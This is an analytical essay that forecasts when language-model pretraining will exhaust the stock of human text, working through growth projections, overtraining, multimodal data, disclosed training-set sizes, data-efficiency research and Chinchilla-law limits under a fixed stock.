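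For much of what people write about, no program can check the answer. Examples include whether an essay on the causes of the First World War is convincing and how a court should weigh two conflicting precedents. Developers often have another model grade such answers. The grader's judgments come from its own training, which draws on the same human text, so this is closer to distillation than to checking.

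Software can check a statement about a particular person or place, such as a town's population, against a reference work only if somebody has already written the fact down. Such checks can remove errors from synthetic text, but they can't supply facts that the human text lacks. New facts about people and places have to come from people who record them or from instruments that measure them.

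## Projecting demand and dating exhaustion

In the running example, the exhaustion date is when a single training run would use text equivalent to 380 trillion new tokens. To estimate the year, a forecaster has to project how fast training sets will grow. Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections, one based on the past sizes of training sets and the other on the computing power that developers are likely to have.

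### Extrapolating past growth

They took about 80 large language models published between 2010 and 2024 from Epoch AI's database and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training-set size over time. The slope is 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so training sets grew by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4, each year. The 95% interval is 0.27 to 0.48, which is 1.9-fold to 3-fold growth. The projected size after t years is:

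D(t) = D₀ × g^t

D₀ is the starting size and g is the yearly growth factor. Villalobos and colleagues started from 10 trillion tokens, a typical size for the largest training sets of early 2024. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the largest training sets would pass 1,000 trillion tokens before 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts the growth slightly higher, at 2.7-fold a year.

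### Deriving growth from computing power

Training sets grew because computing power did, but computing power could grow more slowly if developers run into limits on chips, electricity or money. The other method therefore projects training compute (C) first and converts it into tokens (D) with the compute-optimal formula, D = √(20C/6). Villalobos and colleagues took C from an earlier projection of the largest training runs. The resulting curve stays close to the historical trend until about 2030 and then flattens.

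Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year. If data grew with the square root of compute, it would grow only 2- to 2.2-fold a year. Actual training sets have grown faster, which means that developers were also raising the number of tokens per parameter. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, a 60% yearly rise in that ratio would produce 2.7-fold growth in data.

Compute may also grow more slowly from now on. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs make little economic sense. If compute grows fourfold a year until the start of 2027 and then about 2.9-fold a year because runs stop getting longer, the compute-based date for the running example would move from around the end of 2028 to the second half of 2029. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*,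 the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a training run whose compute grows fourfold a year needs a rising share of the world's chips.

### Combining the projections

The final forecast gives the two projections equal weight:

F(D) = ½ × (F_historical(D) + F_compute(D))

F is the probability that training sets in a given year are no larger than D. If past growth gives a 70% chance that training sets will have passed the stock by some year, and projected compute gives 40%, an equal mixture of the two gives 55%. The weights are a judgment. Villalobos and colleagues thought the historical trend conflicted with reasonable assumptions about compute, but didn't want to discard it.

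The median exhaustion date is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. A training run in 2028 would use about 400 trillion tokens and 5×10^28 FLOP.

A training run of 5×10^28 FLOP looks hard to reach by 2028. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8×10^25 FLOP in July 2024, according to Epoch AI's table of open-weight models, which anyone can download. If the largest run grows 4- to 5-fold a year from there, it would reach 5×10^28 FLOP during 2029. A 2028 date therefore depends on the historical half of the mixture, or on developers training on more text than the formula recommends for their compute.

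### The running example, one input at a time

The running example uses only the historical projection. Setting D(t) equal to the effective stock S and solving for t gives:

t = ln(S/D₀) / ln g

With S = 380 trillion, D₀ = 15 trillion and g = 2.4, t is 3.7 years. The 15 trillion figure comes from Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, so the projected exhaustion date is around the start of 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

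| Change | Exhaustion date |
|---|---|
| Filtering keeps 10% of the text, not 20% | nine to ten months earlier |
| Filtering keeps 40% | nine to ten months later |
| Four passes are worth 1.5 times the unique text, not 3.7 | about a year earlier |
| Repetition is worth 5 times the unique text | four months later |
| Training sets grow 2.7-fold a year, not 2.4-fold | five months earlier |
| They grow 3-fold | nine months earlier |
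| They grow 1.9-fold | a year and a half later |
| The starting size is 10 trillion tokens, not 15 trillion | five to six months later |
| Developers overtrain fivefold | eleven months earlier |
| The stock is ten times larger | 2.6 years later |

The exhaustion date depends on the logarithm of the stock, so even a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by less than three years if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they are nearly 6 times larger after two years and nearly 14 times larger after three. New sources of text that sound enormous therefore often delay exhaustion only slightly. A ten-year delay would require more than 6,000 times as much text.

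Slower growth makes the same error matter more. At 1.9-fold a year, a tenfold error moves the date by 3.7 years.

Errors in the stock and growth estimates can also combine. Villalobos and colleagues give a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens for the effective stock. The smallest stock with the fastest growth puts exhaustion in early 2026, and the largest stock with the slowest growth puts it in early 2031. That is close to the published range, so the rough arithmetic captures most of the uncertainty in the full model.

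### How overtraining brings the date forward

Fivefold overtraining means using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. For the same compute, the model is smaller by a factor of √5 and the training set is larger by the same factor, about 2.2. At the historical rate, training sets grow that much in eleven months. Villalobos and colleagues likewise find that the stock would run out about a year earlier, at about 6×10^27 FLOP. Developers would reach that level between late 2027 and early 2028 if compute keeps growing 4- to 5-fold a year, so with overtraining, even the compute-based date is around 2028.

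The factor of five comes from a small economic model in which a developer divides a fixed amount of compute between training a model and running it for customers. The developer tries to maximise:

profit = I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

I is the number of tokens sold, P is the price per token in units of compute, 2N is the compute needed to generate each token, and 6ND is the training compute. Customers buy more tokens when the model is better or the price is lower. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so overtraining becomes more profitable the more customers care about price.

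If a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.1%, the best policy is to train on close to 20 tokens per parameter. If it raises sales by about 2%, roughly fivefold overtraining is best. When customers are still more sensitive to both price and quality, the best level is around a hundredfold for a run of 5×10^25 FLOP and keeps rising with compute. Nobody has measured these sensitivities for leading models, so fivefold is a guess within a very wide range. Hundredfold overtraining would require ten times as much data and bring the exhaustion date forward by 2.6 years.

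In practice, developers overtrain small models far more than large ones, because overtraining a large model takes so much compute. Meta used 214 tokens per parameter for Llama 3 70B but only 38.5 for Llama 3.1 405B. The fivefold adjustment also fits the compute-based projection better than the running example. The example starts from 15 trillion tokens, a figure that already comes from overtrained models, so applying the adjustment there counts some of the overtraining twice.

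Overtraining seems to have increased very fast since then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. But much of this may reflect the move to mixtures of experts, which activate only a small share of their parameters, so the ratio can rise steeply even if training sets hardly grow. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, had 484 tokens per active parameter but only 15.5 when all parameters are counted.

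### Images, audio and video

In August 2024, two months after the forecast for text, Epoch AI published a report on whether AI training could keep growing until 2030. For text alone, it reached a similar result. Training on about 500 trillion tokens would require 30 times as much data as the largest known training sets, models 30 times larger, and 900 times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would take about five years, which puts the exhaustion date in 2029.

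The report then added other media and arrived at 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. It estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At its central rate of 22 tokens for an image or a second of video, these add roughly 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text. Audio adds only 50 to 100 trillion.

The range is so wide partly because nobody knows how many text tokens a picture is worth. Epoch AI's estimates run from 2 to 290. To illustrate the high end, it combined generous values for every input:

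| Step | Quadrillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 2 |
| 40 trillion images and seconds of video, at 100 tokens each | 4 |
| Total, doubled by 2030 | 12 |
| After filtering out 80% | 2.4 |
| After ten passes | about 20 |

The last step adds less than it appears to, because under the effective-data formula ten passes are equivalent to 7.8 times the unique data, or about 19 quadrillion tokens in all.

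Estimates of the amount of video data are especially unstable. Villalobos and colleagues had put it at 1,350 trillion tokens by assuming that YouTube holds 7% of the world's video, in line with its share of internet traffic. The August report assumed that YouTube holds most of the world's video, which gives about 220 trillion tokens.

The running example's date stays at around the start of 2028 with 400 trillion tokens but moves to mid-2032 with 20 quadrillion. The later date applies to language models only if they can learn from video the sort of thing they now learn from text, and Epoch AI found little research on whether they can. Epoch AI still expected electricity to limit training before data did. A compute-optimal run of 2×10^29 FLOP, the largest it thought feasible for 2030, would need about 820 trillion tokens, which is about twice the running example's stock but well within the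 multimodal range.

### Training sets disclosed since the forecast

On the 2.4-fold trend, the largest training set should have reached about 150 trillion tokens by December 2026. The sizes developers have published are much smaller. Most of the figures below come from the *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a table of open-weight models with quotations from their technical reports. The DeepSeek V4 figure comes from DeepSeek itself.

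| Model | Released | Trillions of tokens | On trend for that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 40 | 36 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | May 2025 | 36 | 39 |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) | July 2025 | 23 | 45 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | December 2025 | 25 | 65 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 30.5 | 69 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | 28.5 | 75 |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | over 32 | 86 |

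Growth in training data followed the trend for a year and then stopped. Llama 4 Scout was slightly above the trend, but none of the later models in the table used as much data. A year later, DeepSeek V4 used less than 40% of the amount the trend predicted. Individual companies still increased their training sets. DeepSeek went from 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 to more than double that in 16 months, but this is only about 1.8-fold growth a year.

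These totals also overstate the use of new human text. Kimi K2.5's figure combines 15.5 trillion tokens from the training of *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) with another 15 trillion from later training that included images and other media (SiliconANGLE, 2026). More than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee, were synthetic. The totals also count repeated text. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model, 801, whose developers collected 10.5 trillion unique tokens but trained it on 11.8 trillion.

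One possible explanation is that the stock is far smaller than Villalobos and colleagues thought. An effective stock of 38 trillion tokens, a tenth of the one in the running example, would have run out in mid-2025, just when growth stopped. But if the effective stock is 3.7 times the unique text, it would contain only about 10 trillion unique tokens. The newly formed team behind 801 collected slightly more than that, though some of it was synthetic, and is very unlikely to have found everything worth using on the web.

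A shortage of easily available text is more plausible. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion raw tokens, and keeping 20% leaves 26 trillion. Several recent training sets are about that size or larger, so a developer who relies on Common Crawl may already have to repeat text, accept worse pages or find other sources. Four passes over 26 trillion tokens are equivalent to 96 trillion, a size that training sets would have reached in mid-2026 on the 2.4-fold trend.

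Developers may also need additional text less. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that growth in human data could slow as companies spent more of their compute on reinforcement learning. It cites an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 needed tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers for reinforcement learning, from which it generated trillions of tokens. The published dataset sizes can't be used to separate this explanation from a shortage of convenient text, and both probably contribute.

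### What leading companies don't disclose

All the models in the table have open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the training-set sizes of their leading models, so the best-known forecast of data exhaustion cannot be checked against figures from the companies likely to run out of data first.

A forecaster can only infer the size of the leading companies' training sets from compute. If the largest runs have grown 4- to 5-fold a year since Llama 3.1 405B, they now use 1 to 2×10^27 FLOP. The compute-optimal formula gives 60 to 75 trillion tokens for that much compute, and fivefold overtraining raises this to 130 to 170 trillion. The companies' training sets could therefore be on trend or less than half the size the trend predicts. The inference also assumes that all the compute goes into pretraining, which is increasingly doubtful.

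Open-weight developers are also disclosing less about their training data. Moonshot AI did not disclose the training data for Kimi K3 when it launched the model in July 2026, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. DeepSeek describes the pretraining data for V4 only as public and licensed. NVIDIA's page for the larger V4 model lists the training-data size as "More than 10 Trillion Tokens", which is true, but DeepSeek's own figure is more than three times as large. Even with an exact total, readers can tell little about how much human text a developer has used unless they also know the number of unique tokens and the synthetic share.

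The exhaustion date now depends heavily on the undisclosed training runs. The table keeps the stock at 380 trillion tokens and restarts the projection from December 2026.

| Largest training set in December 2026 | Growth from then on | Exhaustion date |
|---|---|---|
| 150 trillion tokens, on trend | 2.4-fold a year | around the start of 2028 |
| 60 trillion, compute-optimal | 2-fold | second half of 2029 |
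| 40 trillion, as for Llama 4 Scout | 2.4-fold | mid-2029 |
| 40 trillion | 1.45-fold, the average since April 2024 | around the start of 2033 |

Developers that publish their figures now seem likely to run out of training data later than 2028. A leading company that has kept overtraining large models could still run out in 2028, but 2029 or later seems more likely.

### Running out in one run

Training doesn't consume text, so a company that uses the whole effective stock in one run can use it all again for its next model, and so can its competitors. The supply of new text stops growing as fast as training runs do, but the existing text stays as useful as it was.

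The web will also keep growing. Epoch AI's August 2024 report assumes it will grow about 7% a year, which would add text worth 27 trillion new tokens to the running example's stock in the year after exhaustion. But a run that stayed on the 2.4-fold trend would need 530 trillion more tokens than the year before. Developers could also loosen their filters, though most of the discarded text has little value.

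An individual developer can run short of data much sooner. The estimate of 380 trillion assumes access to everything in Google's index, in every language, and no company is known to have collected all of that.

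## Measuring how fast training needs less data

The exhaustion date also depends on training methods. A developer who learns to reach the same performance with half as much text has in effect doubled the stock. Most published estimates of how fast training is becoming more efficient measure savings in computing power, but a method that saves compute may not save any text.

### Compute, unique tokens and better tokens

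Forecasts often confuse three quantities, which affect the demand for text in different ways.

| Quantity | What improves | Effect on demand for text |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | The same result takes fewer operations | Can rise or fall |
| Data efficiency | The same result takes fewer unique tokens | Falls |
| Data quality | Each token teaches the model more | Runs need fewer tokens, but each one takes more raw text to find |

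*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) shows the gap between the first two. It tests a training method that does part of the computation twice. An ordinary model of the same size needed 1.38 times as many tokens to reach the same loss, so the method needs 27% less text. But the repeated computation adds 25% to the compute per token, so the ordinary model needs only 1.10 times as much compute. A developer with plenty of text would gain little from the method, because a larger ordinary model uses the extra compute about as well.

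A gain in compute efficiency can even increase the demand for text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the switch from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, assuming developers followed each rule in turn. The saving came from training smaller models on more text.

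Better filtering can save compute but require more raw data. DataComp-LM saved a lot of compute with a strict filter but kept about one in every 70 documents.

### How fast compute requirements fall

Software progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which collects the group's work on the subject, counts better algorithms, data and training techniques as software progress. The term therefore covers gains in compute efficiency, including those that come from better data.

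The simplest way to estimate how fast training becomes more efficient is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it, and measure how fast their training compute fell. With few models to compare, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a 5^12-fold improvement, or about 240 million-fold.

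The alternative is to fit a formula to many models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single capability scale and assumes that:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the software. The fitted k is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to raise ln(compute) by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, by using about six times as much compute. Software progress was therefore about 6-fold a year, and about 9-fold among the models with the best software.

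An earlier statistical estimate, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), put the rate at about 3-fold a year. It assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Anson Ho, who worked on that estimate, acknowledges in a February 2026 article for Epoch AI that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower once this is corrected for. Ho also collected the other published estimates, and his own best guess is 10-fold a year.

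| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| The same, models with the best software | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Ho's figure is higher partly because he includes gains from the stages after pretraining, for which there is very little public data. He gives his range an 80% probability and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a narrower range of 2- to 6-fold a year, taken from a 2024 study.

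Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known figures of about 3- to 4-fold a year and argues that they measure different things. Two are about training, but the third is about the cost of running a model of a given ability, which has fallen mostly because developers distil large models into small ones. Distillation can also distort training estimates if they leave out the compute used to train the large "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

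### Whether the gains came from data

If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, it would have risen a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone could produce such a gain, because the two models have fairly similar designs.

He credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that most of the gain came from data. Developers used to train on more or less raw web pages. They now use heavily processed and often synthetic text, chosen or written for the tasks they want a model to do well. Millidge points out that Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to training data. He presents this as a judgment from experience and suggests testing it by using the same amount of compute to train models with old and new methods on both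 old and new text.

A September 2026 experiment that Gundlach and colleagues cite did almost exactly this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers picked one public model recipe (architecture and training settings) and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo 2. The oldest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained filter to select text from crawls of the whole web.

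The researchers trained combinations of the two with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and tested the models on ten benchmarks. They then compared how much compute the old and new versions needed to reach the same score.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute saving, at 10^19 FLOP | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer text, same recipe | 12-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Newer recipe, same text | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

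Multiplying the first two savings would give 44-fold, about three times what the researchers found when they changed both. The gap is surprising because the benchmark scores were nearly additive, with a fixed bonus for each recipe and each text collection explaining 88% of the variation. Whatever the reason, a forecaster should use the joint figure rather than the product of the separate ones.

The experiment supports Millidge, but only at a very small scale. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly 4 million times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Large models have capacity to spare for mediocre text, so better filtering may help them less. Many changes to model recipes also help keep enormous training runs from failing, a benefit that can't be measured in a small run.

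The benchmarks were easy, mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and models score better on them when trained on similar text. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers also left out synthetic data and text commissioned from experts, both of which leading companies use heavily.

None of the runs was short of text either. A compute-optimal run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText can supply without repetition. The 12-fold saving therefore measures data quality and doesn't show how well a developer could manage with less text.

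### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues explain the fast estimates differently. They trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the move to the transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models), together cut compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7.

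They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading architecture before 2017, at different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss target and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolated a 352-fold advantage for a typical large training run in 2023. Multiplying this by the 3.7-fold saving from the Chinchilla rule and the 2.6-fold saving from everything else gave a total saving of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year.

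On this account, two innovations produced 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms, and the gain from them grew as developers spent more on compute. The measured rate also depends on which architecture is used for comparison. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with dense transformers, because their advantage over dense transformers stays at a factor of two.

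The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. The team also didn't run its own comparison of datasets. It estimated from other studies that better data gave a gain of threefold or less, and left that gain out of the total because the estimate was so uncertain.

Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. One of the coauthors has objected to attributing the remainder to data. It could also come from better tokenizers, errors in the extrapolation or many small innovations. The coauthor added that the paper measures loss, which has no simple relationship to how well a model performs tasks.

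This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the September 2026 experiment, which measured benchmark scores. Text that teaches a model to answer exam questions can raise those scores a lot while barely improving its predictions of ordinary web pages. Ho thinks both explanations matter. He notes that models improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

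His team had earlier tried to estimate how much software progress came from using data better and how much came from using parameters better. Most of the gain seemed to come from data, but small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse that result, so it is little help.

If much of software progress depends on scale, it won't automatically continue at past rates when text runs short, because a developer who can't usefully train a larger model also loses the efficiency gains that would have come with it.

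### Learning more from the same text

A more direct approach is to fix the amount of text and look for a training method that learns more from it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) did this with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. Its baseline was the usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model, with the best number of epochs for each size. This stopped improving results quite early, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

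Data efficiency was measured against a baseline trained on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. A curve fitted to the baseline's loss shows how much text it would need to match a new method. If the baseline would need 400 million tokens to match a method that used 200 million, the method's data efficiency is 2.

The first improvement was stronger regularization, meaning techniques that stop a model from memorising its training text. For the largest models, the best setting for weight decay, one such technique, was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, performance kept improving as models got larger. The best model was 2.09 times as data-efficient as the baseline, and the team estimated 2.29 times for an infinitely large model.

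The second was an ensemble, a group of models that differ only in their random starting points and the order in which they see the text. Averaging their predictions works better than training one large model, perhaps because each model picks up different patterns. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each were 3.75 times as data-efficient as the baseline. The often-quoted figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to an infinite number of models, each infinitely large.

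An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, since every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues therefore had eight models with 300 million parameters each generate text, then trained a single model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original human text. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model trained in the ordinary way. Even when the generated text came from just one model, a new model of the same size trained on it could outperform the first, as long as it also trained on the human text.

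They also report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion. But the ordinary run used an earlier paper's settings. At 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised the average score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so part of the gain came from fixing poor settings.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report a 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency for models trained from scratch, using 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens. They trained for up to 960 passes over the text and saved a copy of the model every two passes. Each new copy learned partly from the one before it, and the final prediction was a weighted average of many copies' predictions. They measured the gain against nanochat, a public training recipe. An ordinary ensemble of eight models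 reached about 10-fold by the same measure, so the new method improved on that ensemble by only about 1.3 times.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined strong weight decay with a different kind of regularization, in which models trained on each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, in tests with 200 to 400 million tokens and up to 1.4 billion parameters. The benefit grew with model size, although the extra pass adds to the compute. The gain on actual tasks is less clear. The largest improvement was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would score 50%.

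### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are a more radical alternative. They learn to fill in tokens that the training software has hidden at random, using the text on both sides, whereas ordinary models learn to predict the next token. The software hides different tokens on each pass, so the same passage gives the model a new exercise.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models did best after about 50 epochs, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500. In the effective-data formula, R* was about 500 for diffusion models and about 15 for autoregressive models.

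Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that a diffusion model with a billion parameters, trained on 500 million unique tokens, matched an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion unique tokens, so it was at least three times as data-efficient. In a larger test, they trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model performed better.

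Diffusion models need a lot of compute to get this benefit. With a single pass over the text, they need up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary models to reach the same loss. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* that the best diffusion run for a fixed compute budget also uses two to five times as much text. Diffusion therefore saves text only when a developer repeats it many times. With an R* of 500, four passes make the text worth 4.0 times its unique size, hardly more than the 3.7 in the running example. After 100 passes, the text is worth 91 times its unique size, compared with 16 in the running example, but 100 passes take 25 times as much compute as four for a model of the same size.

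Even the advantage with heavy repetition may come mostly from a weak comparison, because the ordinary models in these studies used the standard weight decay. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens:

| Model | Loss with standard weight decay | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The figures for diffusion models are upper bounds on their true loss, so the two kinds of model are about equal when both are trained with strong weight decay.

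Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached a similar conclusion by training a 600-million-parameter model for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Hiding random input tokens gave an ordinary model nearly all of the diffusion model's advantage. Dropout helped even more, raising the ordinary model's average on six tests from 46.8% to 51.3%, above the diffusion model's 48.1%. The threefold gain from diffusion is therefore mostly another measurement of the gain from regularization, and forecasters shouldn't add it to the gain that Kim and colleagues found.

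### What the gains would be worth at the frontier

The running example has 102 trillion unique tokens, about 64,000 times as many as the largest set in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Kim and colleagues expect the gains to persist with more text, because their curves for the different methods have nearly the same slope. If the full 5.17-fold gain held at 102 trillion tokens, it would delay the exhaustion date by less than two years. The 2.29-fold gain from regularization would delay it by eleven months.

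The larger gain is very unlikely by then because it would take so much compute. Training five 1.4-billion-parameter models for 16 passes each over 200 million tokens takes about 11,000 times as much compute as one compute-optimal pass. At the same ratio, training on 102 trillion tokens would take about 3.5×10^31 FLOP, 700 times as much as the four-pass run in the running example.

Frontier models would also have less overfitting to correct, because they would have fewer parameters per unique token. The model in the running example would have 0.2, while Kim and colleagues' largest models had seven. Regularization could still make four passes over the same text worth closer to four times as much unique text. That gain would be large if four passes are otherwise worth only 1.5 times the unique text, but trivial if they are already worth 3.7 times. Chai and Xiong likewise note that the point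 where more compute stops helping depends on the training recipe. A forecaster should therefore account for better regularization when choosing the repetition multiplier, rather than multiplying the data stock by a separate factor.

### Counting the same gain twice

Better filtering creates the same problem on a larger scale. Most estimates of software progress come from released models, which developers trained on better text each year. The estimates already include any gain from that better text, so a forecaster who extends the past rate and then adds a gain from better filtering counts it twice.

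The error grows quickly. If software progress is 3-fold a year, and data and model recipes contributed in the same proportions as in the September 2026 experiment, data accounts for about 2.05-fold a year and model recipes for 1.46-fold. These proportions come from very small models, so the table is only an illustration.

| Assumption | Software gain after three years |
|---|---|
| The past rate continues | 27-fold |
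| The past rate continues, with a separate gain for better data | about 230-fold |
| Gains from data stop, and gains from recipes continue | about 3-fold |

The second row is wrong. The third is a real possibility, because developers can improve their selection from a fixed stock of web pages only up to a point. Extending the past rate assumes that they will keep finding better text as fast as before, through filtering, synthetic data or new sources. A forecast that assumes a shortage of good text should therefore also assume slower software progress.

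The amount of data is also easy to count twice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithms and data as three separate drivers of progress, with training compute growing about 5-fold a year and training sets about 2.5-fold. But larger training sets are one reason compute grows, since the formula for training compute, C = 6ND, already includes every token the model processes. Multiplying 5 by 2.5 would count those tokens twice, and multiplying the result by software progress would count better data twice as well. Effective compute, which some safety frameworks use in their triggers, avoids both errors only if better data enters the calculation solely through the software multiplier.

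## Calculating what a fixed stock does to model performance

Suppose a developer has used the whole effective stock, so D stays at 380 trillion tokens, but can still buy more computing power. In pretraining, it can use that power only on a larger model trained on the same text, a strategy that Epoch AI calls undertraining. The Chinchilla law gives an estimate of how much this would help.

### The lowest possible loss

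With the published constants, the data term of the law is 410.7/(3.8×10^14)^0.28, or 0.034. The model's loss therefore can't fall below 1.69 + 0.034 = 1.724, however large the model is.

Under the law, the compute-optimal model for 380 trillion tokens has 1.7 trillion parameters and takes 4×10^27 FLOP to train. Its predicted loss is 1.752, of which 0.028 comes from its limited size. An infinitely large model trained on the same tokens would therefore reduce the loss by only 1.6%.

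That figure is easier to judge as the extra compute that would have given the same improvement with unlimited text. At the law's best split, the size term is β/α times the data term. Removing it divides the reducible loss (everything above E) by 1 + β/α, which is 1.82. With unlimited text, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the same improvement would take this many times more compute:

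(1 + β/α)^(1/α + 1/β) = 1.82^6.5 ≈ 50

Villalobos and colleagues did a similar calculation with 300 trillion tokens and different constants. They found that undertraining can match up to two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling. This roughly agrees with the factor of 50 calculated above, which is 1.7 orders of magnitude.

The formula doesn't include the size of the stock. If the stock is really 110 trillion tokens, the developer reaches the limit with a smaller run, but larger models are still worth at most another factor of 50.

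| Compute, relative to the start | Loss with fixed text | Loss with unlimited text | Fixed-text run is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.752 | 1.752 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.737 | 1.734 | 6 |
| 100 | 1.730 | 1.721 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 1.727 | 1.711 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 1.725 | 1.705 | 40 |
| No limit | 1.724 | 1.69 | 50 |

The returns to additional compute diminish gradually. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year while the stock of text stays fixed, the first year's growth improves performance as much as a 3.7-fold increase would with unlimited text. The equivalent increase falls to 2.5-fold in the second year, 1.9-fold in the third and 1.3-fold in the fifth. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that undertraining could let progress continue, at a slowing rate, for three to six years, using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. The loss keeps falling throughout, so pretraining doesn't stop helping in any particular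 year.

### How much depends on the constants

The factor of 50 assumes that the developer starts from the law's best split, which is 218 tokens per parameter at this scale. That ratio is so far above 20 partly because the two published exponents differ. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* derives a best ratio proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is compute. With the published constants, the ratio rises by a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute.

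A developer who had followed the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would already have a model with 19 trillion parameters. Its size term would be only 0.012, so making it larger would help much less. An infinitely large model trained on the same stock would match a run with unlimited text and about eight times the starting compute, assuming that run also used 20 tokens per parameter.

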